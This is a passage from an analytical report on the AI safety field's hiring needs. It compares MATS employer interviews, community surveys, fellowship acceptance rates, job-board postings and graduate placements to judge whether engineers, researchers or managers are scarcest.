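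Wentworth's exchange with Leo Gao is the most relevant to the courses. Gao, an AI researcher, thought interpretability might turn out to be a real step toward solving alignment, and Wentworth largely agreed. His criticism wasn't aimed at interpretability, which he said could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. Interpretability takes up more of ARENA's material than any other subject, so a newcomer who writes code there may be learning the kind of experimental work Wentworth objected to least.

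What happens after such a program may matter more. The physics student who asked for advice was warned that MATS could use up the energy they needed for original thinking, because they would soon have to apply for an extension and write a grant proposal for a recognizable project. A MATS staff member disagreed about the value of mentorship but agreed about grants, and wanted some participants to have one to two years of funding to explore without six-month deadlines.

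## What employers said in interviews and surveys

From 2023 on, several organizations asked employers directly what kinds of people they lacked. In the most detailed attempt, MATS interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, for 30 minutes to two hours each. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists and policy experts, and all spoke anonymously.

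MATS explained in a footnote that its project began as an investigation of the "oft-repeated" idea that AI safety was mainly short of research leadership. That was close to the opposite of what Jones had claimed in his post a little over two years earlier.

MATS found this idea somewhat accurate. It fitted mid-sized organizations with overstretched leaders, though even they often needed someone good with people more than someone with deep research insight. Most smaller organizations had formed around a founder's vision or found senior advisers early, so they already had plenty of ideas to work with.

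### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorted people in the field into three types. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next one. MATS's main example was Ethan Perez, who does most of his work in quick scripts. A Connector finds new research directions by linking experiments to theory, as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris have done. An Amplifier knows enough to be a useful researcher but contributes mainly by making others more productive, either by managing people and projects or by communicating.

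These types don't correspond to the roles of engineer and research lead. Most of the engineers Jones described would count as Iterators, but so does Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research. An employer that wants Iterators may therefore want someone to build software, design experiments, or do both.

MATS ranked the needs of four kinds of employer. It counted independent researchers as one kind, although it relied on their funders' views for that group.

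| Kind of employer | Wanted most | Wanted next | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | Many experiments waiting |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Growth creates management work |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer established directions |

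The first row gives evidence that experiments were waiting, which Jones's argument lacked. The people MATS interviewed at large companies said they had a large backlog, along with questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also required very strong software skills in virtually every role, because a weaker developer could easily get lost in their large codebases.

The employers were most excited about hiring experienced people with a strong background in machine learning who could plan and run a whole series of experiments. Jones, by contrast, wanted great software engineers and thought they could pick up machine learning in a few months. Such an engineer could help with experiments that were ready to run, but probably not with questions that still needed an experiment designed.

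In the second row, small groups put Iterators ahead of machine-learning engineers. This is the most direct comparison of researchers and engineers in the interviews, and it counts against the claim that engineers were the scarcest input. But the evidence is weak because MATS didn't publish how many small groups it spoke to or how strong their preference was, and an engineer with some research ability could fall into either category.

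The last row is partly guesswork. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new ones. MATS inferred from this that the funders would prefer Iterators. Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the companies and small groups did.

The scarcity of each type also depended on where employers looked. MATS thought Amplifiers were in good supply outside AI safety, since ordinary business experience teaches most of what they need. Employers could also find Iterators outside the field, but might have to train them for six months or more. Connectors were almost impossible to hire from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it. The field was still short of Amplifiers because too few were coming in from other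 professions and too few technical staff were moving into management.

MATS decided to favor Iterators in its admissions, partly because it found them easier to place in jobs. Many applicants hoped to become Connectors, but few employers wanted to hire one. When asked whether their organization could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee said there were already a lot of such people and many of their ideas weren't very good.

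### Fifty Iterators and ten managers

One of the MATS authors added in the comments that many interviewees had described wanting about 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two Connectors. These numbers describe the staff of a larger organization rather than a ranking of the three types, since the 50 Iterators would be much less useful without the ten managers.

The same author estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, reasoning that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators and is responsible for roughly half of what the team produces. The estimate holds only if the organization couldn't have taken on those Iterators without the manager and can find them afterward.

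So an employer could want five times as many Iterators as managers and still gain more from its next manager than from its next Iterator. MATS's rankings don't make clear whether interviewees were thinking of the value of their next hire or of how many people they hoped to hire. This makes the first place of Iterators at large companies hard to interpret. (The author also pointed out that many organizations promote managers from within, which reduces the number they need to find elsewhere.)

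Another reader wondered whether the next Iterator would add little if 100 people already worked on interpretability, since they had presumably done most of the easy work. The author replied that each of the interviewees' research programs could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it weren't for a lack of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. The author would have raised the reader's figure of 100 "by a few" orders of magnitude. If taken literally, that means at least tens of thousands of people, which is hard to believe as an estimate. The reply is more useful as a description of what limits the programs' growth, because it again treats management as a tighter limit than the supply of experimenters.

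### Objections from readers, including one at Anthropic

One commenter objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they needed was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founding new organizations and hoped to return to the subject.

The objection is a good one, because MATS itself found that most small groups form around one Connector's ideas and so have no vacancy for a second. These groups would show little interest in Connectors even if the field badly needed more of them. MATS had also defined technical AI safety as research on current and foreseeable kinds of AI, with a preference for theory that has a strong basis in experiment. This definition left out some of the people most likely to want a Connector, and another reader complained that it left out theoretical mathematics, which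 is surely technical.

The most specific objection came from a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, who doubted that large laboratories always needed Iterators most. The team had announced in April 2024 that managers were its most important hires, because its growth would probably depend on having enough of them. It was struggling to find people with research or engineering experience who enjoyed managing and cared about the team's research. The commenter also thought MATS had underrated research engineers. The team had recently found millions of interpretable features in one of Anthropic's production models, and the commenter said this would have been completely impossible without engineers solving very hard problems.

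If engineers made an important result possible, as this comment says, they were clearly valuable, which supports the weaker claim about engineers. But the team put managers first among its needs, which is some evidence against the stronger claim that engineers are the bottleneck. The team was part of Anthropic, which had once said it was short of engineers above all. One team can't represent the whole company, but this one needed an unusual amount of engineering, so one would have expected it to put engineers first.

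The MATS author saw no conflict with the interviews, reasoning that research engineers were mostly Iterators with somewhat different technical requirements and that some MATS fellows could become strong research engineers. The author also predicted that if management became a severe bottleneck, Anthropic would make the manager's job less demanding, as DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads.

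The team's needs had changed by January 2026. *Research Manager, Interpretability*, a notice on Anthropic's website that month, says the team has no open manager posts but is actively adding research engineers and research scientists. The manager it describes works alongside a separate research lead, the kind of division the MATS author had predicted, although Anthropic doesn't say when or why it adopted this arrangement.

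Anthropic told applicants in *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, an undated job notice that was online in 2026, that "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck" as the research has matured. The interpretability team now uses its methods in safety audits of new models, which have deadlines. Its engineers run training jobs across thousands of chips and process petabytes of data on models' internal activity. Anthropic asks for at least 5 to 10 years' experience of building software and requires no research experience.

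This is the closest any laboratory has come to repeating Jones's claim, and it describes the kind of person he wanted. But Anthropic now calls engineering only "a" bottleneck, and it is recruiting again, so the same caution applies as with Jones's post. The advertised salaries are $315,000 to $560,000 for engineers and $340,000 to $425,000 for managers. They don't show which group is scarcer, because the wider range for engineers may only mean that the job is open to people at more levels of seniority.

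In 2024 the same team called managers its most important hire, and by 2026 it called engineering a bottleneck. Each statement could have been true at the time, since hiring managers would have let the team supervise more engineers than it had.

### The second round of interviews

John Teichman interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. A minority of them worked on policy. Teichman described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

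By this account, employers most lacked senior people who could supervise and mentor others. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality falls, so an organization can't grow with money alone. Employers therefore hired almost nobody who would need much supervision, and looked for experienced researchers who could set their own direction and contribute immediately.

Some larger organizations clearly had the capacity to grow, but their internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring, so a lack of people was only part of the difficulty.

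Employers also had trouble telling which candidates could work alone. They relied heavily on having worked with someone before, or on a recommendation from a colleague they trusted, and gave little weight to ordinary academic references. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could look at four or five times as many people. These views conflict, but both suggest that some capable people were going unhired because employers couldn't identify them.

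### Two kinds of technical job at the large companies

Teichman found that the large AI companies divided technical safety work into two tracks. People in research roles test new ideas, and people in implementation roles build the ones that work into the company's products. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS concluded that nobody can learn implementation work outside such a company.

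The implementation jobs call for senior software engineers, usually with years of industry experience. The companies fill most of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Fellows from outside have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they know a specialty such as evaluating language models.

Laboratories can need very good engineers while people trained in AI safety programs struggle to get hired as engineers, partly because the people best placed to fill those jobs already work in another department of the same company. Anthropic was too new in 2021 to have such a department.

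Employers still listed deeper technical training, of the kind bootcamps provide, among the gaps in candidates' skills. They also wanted people who could find their way around a large codebase, judge how much care to put into code based on how long it would be used, and coordinate with other teams. ARENA's small, self-contained exercises give little practice in any of these. MATS called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

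### What employers expected AI to change

Some teams at the large companies told Teichman that in three years AI had completely changed how they worked. They were moving toward agents that could build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools, because they noticed when an agent had designed something badly and corrected it. Junior engineers more often accepted what the agent wrote, and someone else had to rewrite it later.

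Organizations therefore expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste, good judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. These expectations, from late 2025, may not match what the agents can actually do, but they affect whom employers are willing to train.

The technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked, but had the impression that the three types remained useful and that laboratories increasingly wanted people who were a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste.

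### Surveys of the wider community

Surveys reached people MATS didn't, but few included questions about engineers. In 2023, the organizers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. Justen, Base and Li, who ran the survey at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked which groups the field should make more effort to reach. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning.

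Eleven respondents did technical work, eleven worked on governance, and three of them did both. The technical respondents rated doctoral students as highly as security experts, and academics as highly as current policymakers. In written answers, many respondents asked for more senior people, including senior machine-learning researchers.

These results are consistent with the field wanting researchers more than engineers, but the question was about outreach. Respondents might have put students ahead of experienced engineers because students are easier to persuade, or because fewer people were trying to reach students. Justen, Base and Li also warned that people had answered quickly, and that the sample was better described as experts known to experienced staff at their organization than as the field.

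The following year's survey covered effective altruism as a whole. In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) asked 25 attendees how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. On a scale from 1 to 7, leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, while philosophical training came last at 3.0. Most technical skills scored lower than management, and software development was among the least valued.

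The low rating for software development is very weak evidence about AI safety's need for engineers. The respondents thought only about 27% of the movement's money should go to work on AI. The organizers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on funding decisions and the movement's public image, and had invited some because they worked in communications and fundraising. Such a group could rate software development low even if every AI safety team badly needed programmers.

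Moss and Sleegers also asked how much money would make up for leaving a post unfilled. The average answer was about $272,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. Respondents said these questions were hard, and their answers often differed by a factor of 100 or more. Still, by the median, senior hires were valued at four to five times as much as junior ones on every question of this kind. This is a real comparison between two kinds of worker, which the 2018 figures from 80,000 Hours lacked, but it doesn't separate engineers from researchers.

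The survey closest to AI safety employers outside MATS is 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). Its 38 respondents ran leading organizations trying to make advanced AI go well. They had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Engineers weren't on the list, but some of the organizations may have employed few engineers, and the people who are hardest to find aren't necessarily those whose work would add the most.

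### BlueDot's two answers

For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. Their main difficulty was finding people who could take charge of work independently and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. The article's examples include engineers who can turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague who is stuck, as well as research, policy and communications leads.

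This agrees with what Teichman heard about experience and independence, and it doesn't rule out a need for engineers. Another reason for the shortage, according to BlueDot, is that the employers were small organizations, with fewer than 50 staff, and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies. Some of the shortage might therefore disappear if they could pay more, even without more qualified people. Anthropic is in a different position, with salaries for interpretability engineers starting at $315,000.

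BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an advertisement for an online event, instead described the field's biggest talent bottleneck as generalists, such as program managers, operators, chiefs of staff and founders. The title is close to Jones's. Both of BlueDot's statements can be true, since a chief of staff also has to work independently. But BlueDot was promoting its own course in one and an event in the other, and neither shows whether an employer who can afford only one hire would gain more from an operator or an engineer.

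Experience in other fields doesn't seem to be enough to get into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience who found entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, operations, law and other fields. If employers are short of senior people and senior people can't get in, the shortage is probably of people who combine experience with knowledge of AI safety. MATS's interviews also suggest this, because outsiders lack references from trusted colleagues.

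### How much of the evidence comes from MATS

In late April 2026, a newcomer to AI safety reviewed every post and document they could find on hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years. The reviewer concluded that the field had strong programs for training junior researchers but lacked senior researchers to mentor them, and that operations staff and grantmakers were also scarce. The reviewer suspected a shortage of leaders too, but found no systematic data to confirm it, and found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

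Apart from the section on grantmakers, much of the review relied on what MATS and its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, had published. The reviewer warned that this could bias the review in ways that were hard to predict, and asked other organizations to publish their own experiences. Kidd and others also gave feedback on a draft.

80,000 Hours also cited Kidd when it told readers in January 2026 that research managers, executives and founders were hard to find. It said other leaders were saying similar things but didn't name them. A reader who had seen the MATS interviews, the 80,000 Hours article and the review might count three sources for the shortage of supervisors, when most of the evidence came from one. Career advice about engineers in 2022 had the same weakness because it relied mostly on Jones.

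Findings also lose detail as people repeat them. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd described the 31 people interviewed in 2024 as leaders or hiring managers at all the major AI safety laboratories, but the original account gave a broader list that included funders, social scientists and policy experts. MATS described its conclusions as a distilled consensus and didn't attribute any view to a person or an organization, so outsiders can't count how many employers shared a given opinion.

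MATS has some stake in the answer. It trains researchers, its staff are mostly Amplifiers by its own account, and a shortage of mentors is a reason to fund a program built on mentoring. However, Kidd said on the podcast that relatively few MATS alumni had gone into Amplifier roles and that the field had no clear way of producing Amplifiers. If MATS had wanted only flattering results, it probably would not have reported strong demand for a kind of worker it seldom supplies.

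Evidence for the shortage of senior people comes from MATS, the written answers to the 2023 survey, and BlueDot's conversations. The evidence that Iterators rank above engineers at small groups comes only from MATS.

### Which of the changes are real

The table lists the main interviews and surveys in order, with BlueDot's undated conversations last.

| Date | Who asked | Who answered | Subject | Wanted most, or hardest to find |
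|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Justen, Base and Li | 19 AI safety experts | Groups the field should reach | Information security experts |
| Early 2024 | MATS | 31 researchers, leaders, funders and others | Employers' needs | Iterators, or Amplifiers at growing groups |
| 2024 | Moss and Sleegers | 25 leaders in effective altruism | Skills for the whole movement | Leadership and strategy |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours | 38 heads of AI organizations | People who are hard to find | Chiefs of staff, policy experience, Mandarin, Europeans who know AI |
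| Late 2025 | MATS | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Needs and limits on hiring | Senior people who can supervise |
| Undated | BlueDot Impact | More than 10 hiring managers | Hiring needs | People who can lead work independently |

The needs listed in the last column change almost every year, probably mostly because the questions and respondents changed. Security experts rank first in 2023 because the question was about outreach, and leadership ranks first in 2024 because the question was about a whole movement that also works on global health and farm animals. Neither result shows that AI safety teams had stopped needing engineers.

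The two rounds of MATS interviews are easier to compare, because the same organization asked similar employers about similar things. Technical employers wanted Iterators both times, so this demand seems to have been stable. But the second round included more policy work and didn't repeat the ranking by organization size, so it can't show whether groups of 10 to 30 people still put Amplifiers first.

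The shortage of senior people, the main finding of the second round, began earlier. Redwood expected in 2021 to have trouble finding people who could lead projects and choose problems, and respondents to the 2023 survey asked for seniority. The number of junior people waiting for a supervisor may have grown since then, which would make the shortage more serious. "Senior" also refers to different jobs in different sources. Teichman's interviewees needed experienced researchers who could mentor others, whereas 80,000 Hours told its readers that a research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher.

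In early 2024, MATS's interviewees made mixed predictions about future needs. By the end of 2025, organizations expected less demand for junior execution, and most of the technical ones expected to value Connectors more. The wording of the questions might account for some of this change, but another obvious cause is that teams at the large companies had by then seen AI change their own work. It should be clear by the end of 2027, when the two years covered by their predictions end, whether the same employers have begun to hire more Connectors.

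## What applications, vacancies and placements show

Interviews show which kinds of people employers think they lack, but not how many people are trying to enter the field or how many jobs are open to them. Training programs and a large job board have published some of these numbers. They show whether the field is short of willing people and what employers ask of them, though they can't show whether an engineer is worth more than a research lead.

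### Applications and acceptance rates

Redwood Research's first bootcamp, MLAB, had 30 places, enough for only 6% of its applicants. Redwood wrote to the applicants it rejected that many of them seemed very promising and competent.

ARENA accepted about 10% of its applicants for its fifth, sixth and seventh runs, but 6% for its eighth, in summer 2026. The table compares these runs with MLAB and the MATS fellowship. The MATS figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), part of an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's admissions data.

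| Program | Applications | Offers or places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB, January 2022 | About 500 | 30 | 6% |
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | About 350 | 33 | 9% |
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | About 280 | 31 | 11% |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | About 370 | 34 | 9% |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 | 6% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 6% |

Some of ARENA's numbers conflict. ARENA reported about 350 applications for its fifth run at the time, but its later report on the seventh run gives about 330, which would make the fifth run's acceptance rate 10%. For the eighth run, ARENA gives both 30 and 35 as the number of offers. The correct number is almost certainly 35, because 27 people started the course and eight others who were selected couldn't attend. With 30 offers, the acceptance rate would have been 5%.

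A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* made a rough guess that acceptance rates had barely changed in about two years, because programs had grown along with interest. That isn't true of ARENA, where applications rose by more than half between the seventh and eighth runs while the number of places stayed about the same. MATS did grow, but not as fast as its pool of applicants. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 120, an increase of 22%. Over the same year, completed applications rose by 52%, from 1,454 to 2,210, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the admissions analysis. (The 2,210 includes seven duplicates.)

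Some fellowships are harder to get into than either. Pivotal, which runs a research and policy fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programs accept 1% to 5%. The newcomer who reviewed the evidence on hiring in April 2026 found that many fellowships accept less than 3%, and expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programs in 2026. Both estimates relied partly on research the reviewer had not yet published.

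Acceptance rates make the competition look worse than it is, because the same people apply to several programs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five fellowships, each with 40 places. Each fellowship accepts 4% of its applicants, but there are 200 places in total, so up to 20% of the people can get in somewhere. The share would be lower if the strongest candidates received several offers.

Even so, many people clearly want to enter the field. Jones thought in 2021 that Anthropic was short of engineers partly because engineers didn't know they were wanted. That explanation is less plausible now, at least for people who already follow AI safety, though experienced engineers elsewhere may still not know they are wanted. The number of applications doesn't show how many applicants could do an engineer's job.

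### Why MATS rejected so many people

A low acceptance rate may mean that most applicants were unsuitable, or only that the program had no room for them. MATS's figures for summer 2026 help distinguish the two. A language model screened out 212 people who clearly didn't meet a minimum standard. MATS then scored everyone left and removed another 1,187, mainly to shrink the pool to a size mentors could review. The remaining 804 applied to particular mentors, who looked more closely at 519 of them and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put 63 on a waiting list.

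Only about a tenth of the 2,077 people without an offer had failed to meet the minimum standard. More than half were turned down because others had scored higher. At least one mentor had been willing to rank each of the 63 people on the waiting list, and mentors might have ranked more people if each could have taken more than one or two fellows.

In the score for empirical research, research skill counted for 50%, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Technical execution was itself weighted 50% for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. The two kinds of engineering therefore made up 28% of the total, so an excellent engineer with no research experience would have scored poorly.

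Mentors didn't put much extra weight on engineering either. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, from the same analysis, found that the machine-learning engineering score did not help predict which applicants mentors would rank. Mentors in AI control and oversight did favor software engineers, while interpretability mentors favored mathematics and relevant research experience. But every applicant the mentors saw had already passed a filter that included engineering, so the remaining differences in engineering skill may have been too small to matter. The mentors were also choosing fellows for a few months of research, and an employer filling an engineering post might choose differently.

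The analysis also casts doubt on coding tests. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined three earlier rounds in which MATS used the same test. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the round. But among the 57 to 71 fellows in each round with mentor ratings, test scores had almost no correlation with those ratings (−0.18 to +0.02).

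Most fellows had probably done well on the test, and a test can separate strong programmers from weak ones without ranking the strong ones correctly. The result suggests that programs turn away some good people near the cutoff for reasons unrelated to how well they would have performed. It doesn't mean that people who failed the test would have done as well as the fellows.

### Vacancies for engineers

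80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. The board listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, according to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). In September 2025, the board had more than 300 AI safety jobs open at once.

Most of the jobs were for people with one to nine years of experience. Few were for beginners or senior people, though employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, and they may not advertise such posts publicly.

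*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, by the same newcomer who reviewed the hiring evidence, covers AI safety and security listings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each job with the main skills it requires, and a job can have several tags.

| Employers | Postings | Research | Software engineering | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
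| All | 3,654 | 43% | 21% | 19% |
| Six AI companies | 645 | 37% | 39% | 49% |
| Anthropic alone | 253 | 39% | 42% | 46% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54% | 33% | Not given |

The six companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. About 68% of their postings required software engineering, information security or both. Among the other employers on the board, 17% of postings required software engineering and 44% required research. Someone who knew the field mainly through the AI companies would therefore overestimate its demand for engineers.

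Even the companies' job postings don't show clearly more demand for engineers than for researchers. Anthropic asked for software engineering in about 105 postings and research in about 99. These figures count advertisements, so they don't show which jobs were hardest to fill or would have added most to the company's safety work.

The high figure for security calls for some caution, because 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks can help reduce the largest risks. Many of an AI company's ordinary programming jobs wouldn't qualify, while its security jobs often would, so security makes up a larger share of the board than of the companies' hiring. Demand still seems real, since the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum survey also put security experts first. ARENA's five-week program doesn't cover security, but a newcomer who wants an engineering job at an AI company might do better to learn it than to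 get more practice building transformers.

Of the 758 postings that required software engineering, 362 also required research, and these are the closest to research engineering jobs. That is about 120 a year, or about 250 a year for all software engineering postings. By comparison, 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish fellowships in 2026.

This comparison is rough. Some fellows work on policy, some are students who aren't looking for a job yet, and some will complete more than one fellowship. One posting may cover several jobs, and employers fill other jobs without advertising them. But the gap is so large that correcting for all this probably wouldn't close it.

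OpenAI, like Anthropic, pays engineers well. *AI safety trust and integrity roles proliferate as a standalone career track* (Bennett, 2026) puts the pay of machine learning engineers on OpenAI's Integrity team at $266,000 to $555,000 plus equity. These engineers identify and prevent misuse of the company's products, which is closer to running a service than to research.

Bennett also describes hundreds of people applying for general AI safety vacancies while posts for integrity engineers and for people who attack models to find their weaknesses stay underfilled. If accurate, this would be a clear case of a shortage persisting while many applicants are rejected. But Bennett was writing for a company that runs a job board and benefits when readers believe well-paid jobs are going unfilled.

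### How many graduates found work

ARENA asks participants about their jobs on the last day of each run, when few have had time to find one. After the fourth run, it counted four of 33 participants moving straight into AI safety roles. After the fifth, eight of 28 had confirmed offers for full-time safety work, and most of the eight had them before the course began. These offers were mostly for research scientist jobs or doctoral study rather than the research engineering jobs that ARENA is named after.

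ARENA reported that four of 27 participants had offers after its sixth run. It reported no offers after the seventh, when four of the 29 participants were in a hiring process, 24 were applying or planned to, and one was already working on alignment part-time. After the eighth run, six of 26 had full-time jobs starting within four months, and all six had got them before the course began.

Across these last four runs, 18 of 110 participants had a job or doctoral place by the end of the course, including at least 11 who had secured it before the course began. ARENA directly credits the course with starting only three hiring processes, one in the seventh run and two in the eighth.

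A survey on the last day of a course will miss most of its effect on careers. Larsen had expected safety organizations to turn down Joseph Bloom, an ARENA graduate, in 2023. By the spring of 2025, Bloom was working at the UK AI Security Institute and gave a career talk to ARENA's fifth group. One graduate's success is weak evidence about the others, but it shows why a later survey would be useful.

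MATS has followed its alumni for longer. In 2024, it heard from 72 people who had attended its first four programs. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. Independent research may be valuable, but it isn't evidence that any employer wanted to hire the person doing it.

Only 46% of alumni replied, so the full group had about 157 people. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be about 36% if no non-respondents did, and about 90% if they all did. The true share is probably well between these figures, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. MATS now has 527 alumni and says 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. None of these figures separates engineers from researchers.

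Anthropic says that more than 40% of the first group in its own fellowship later joined the company full-time. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes the original program as having 10 to 15 fellows, so perhaps four to seven people joined. That is a small number, but it is better evidence of demand than a survey, because Anthropic hired these people after watching them work for months.

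### What the job figures can't show

A course's effect on employment is the share of graduates with jobs minus the share who would have had jobs anyway. Programs usually publish only the first number. For ARENA's eighth run, the second number was at least 23%, because that share of participants had jobs lined up before they arrived. The share was still 23% on the last day, so the course had not yet raised employment.

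Selective programs choose people whom employers would also want, so the share of participants who would have found similar jobs anyway is probably high. MATS's alumni could have had good prospects without it. MATS asked them about this, but their answers help only a little, because people are poor judges of what would have happened to them otherwise.

A better method is to compare the last few people a program admitted with the first few it rejected, since the two groups should be similar in ability. ARENA compared applicants near its cutoff in this way, but it couldn't separate what participants learned from what the course signaled to others. When MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their resumes, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The last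 three help a person get noticed even if they haven't become better at the work.

Even if a course's effect on participants is well measured, it might not be an effect on the field. If the number of posts is fixed and employers already have enough good candidates, a course that gets one person hired also causes someone else to be rejected. A course adds to the field's output only if its graduates do the job better than the people they displace, fill posts that would have stayed empty, or persuade someone to pay for new ones.

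### From software engineers to doctoral students

ARENA's intake shifted unevenly from software engineers toward doctoral students, with the latest jump in the summer of 2026. The table includes software engineers with more than a year of professional experience, except in the fourth run, for which ARENA counted only those with more than four years at top companies. The doctoral figure for that run may also leave out students who hadn't finished their doctorates.

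| Run | Participants | Software engineers | With or pursuing a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, September–October 2024 | 33 | 10 | 4 |
| 5, April–May 2025 | 28 | 5 | 11 |
| 6, September–October 2025 | 27 | 6 | 7 |
| 7, January–February 2026 | 29 | 7 | 7 |
| 8, May–June 2026 | 26 | 4 | 12 |

Only one member of the eighth group was working as a software engineer when the course began. Eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships.

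The jump in doctoral students was partly a return to an earlier pattern, since the fifth run had almost as many people with or pursuing doctorates. ARENA said it hadn't chosen that mix deliberately, but that it highly valued serious engagement with AI safety when selecting participants. Most runs had fewer than 30 people, so a change of three or four could also be due to chance.

Doctoral candidates may have become more interested in the field. Their share of MATS applicants rose from 20% to 28% over the four rounds before summer 2026. (The analysis gives 8% for that summer, but its figures for the four education levels add up to only 75%, so the 8% is probably a data error.) ARENA's intake alone can't show whether more doctoral candidates applied or they did better in the selection.

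ARENA is now a poor source of the people AI companies advertise for. At most four of its 26 most recent graduates could come close to the 5 to 10 years of software experience that Anthropic's interpretability team wants.

### How shortage and rejection can coexist

Some employers struggle to fill engineering jobs, yet training programs and employers turn away most applicants. Any good explanation has to account for both facts.

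The small number of posts explains the rejections well. With roughly 250 software engineering jobs advertised a year and thousands of people leaving fellowships, many capable people will be turned down. But employers also say they can't fill every vacancy quickly from a long list of good candidates, as they could if a shortage of posts were the only problem.

A shortage of supervisors could explain both facts, since an employer might need more work done but have nobody free to supervise a junior employee. This shortage was the main finding of MATS's interviews with employers in late 2025. But a lack of mentors doesn't seem to limit MATS itself. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and MATS used 57. A year later it had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, an increase of 75% in mentors but only 22% in fellows. Some of the applicants may have been unsuitable, and mentoring a fellow for a summer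 is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. The figures are therefore evidence against a general shortage of willing mentors, but not against a shortage of managers at employers.

Location keeps some good people out. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* argues that many skilled engineers can't join full-time fellowships overseas, although TARA was also seeking money for its own part-time alternative. Anthropic can't sponsor visas for its fellows, who must have or obtain the right to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada. One MATS alumnus had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints. But many people who can't move presumably never apply, so location better explains why the supply of experienced engineers is small than why so many applicants fail.

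A high threshold of skill and experience is the explanation that best fits the engineering jobs. It explains why a company can offer more than $300,000 and still have posts to fill while programs reject hundreds of people, since few program applicants meet the company's requirements. The April 2026 review found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places is probably not their only reason for rejecting applicants.

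The threshold is only part of the explanation. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) distinguishes near misses, who would have been a good fit if there had been room, from people who need more training, applied to the wrong kind of program, or are unlikely ever to suit the work. It doesn't estimate the size of each group, but MATS's waiting list shows that near misses exist. The poor record of coding tests also suggests that programs sometimes set the threshold in the wrong place.

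A shortage of managers probably raises the hiring threshold too, because an employer with no manager to spare needs people who already work well alone. Engineering jobs are therefore most likely hard to fill because the threshold is high and the lack of managers raises it further, while the small number of posts probably explains many of the other rejections. If so, ARENA's applications could rise by more than half in a few months without making Anthropic's engineering jobs much easier to fill.

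## What AI coding agents do to the need for engineers

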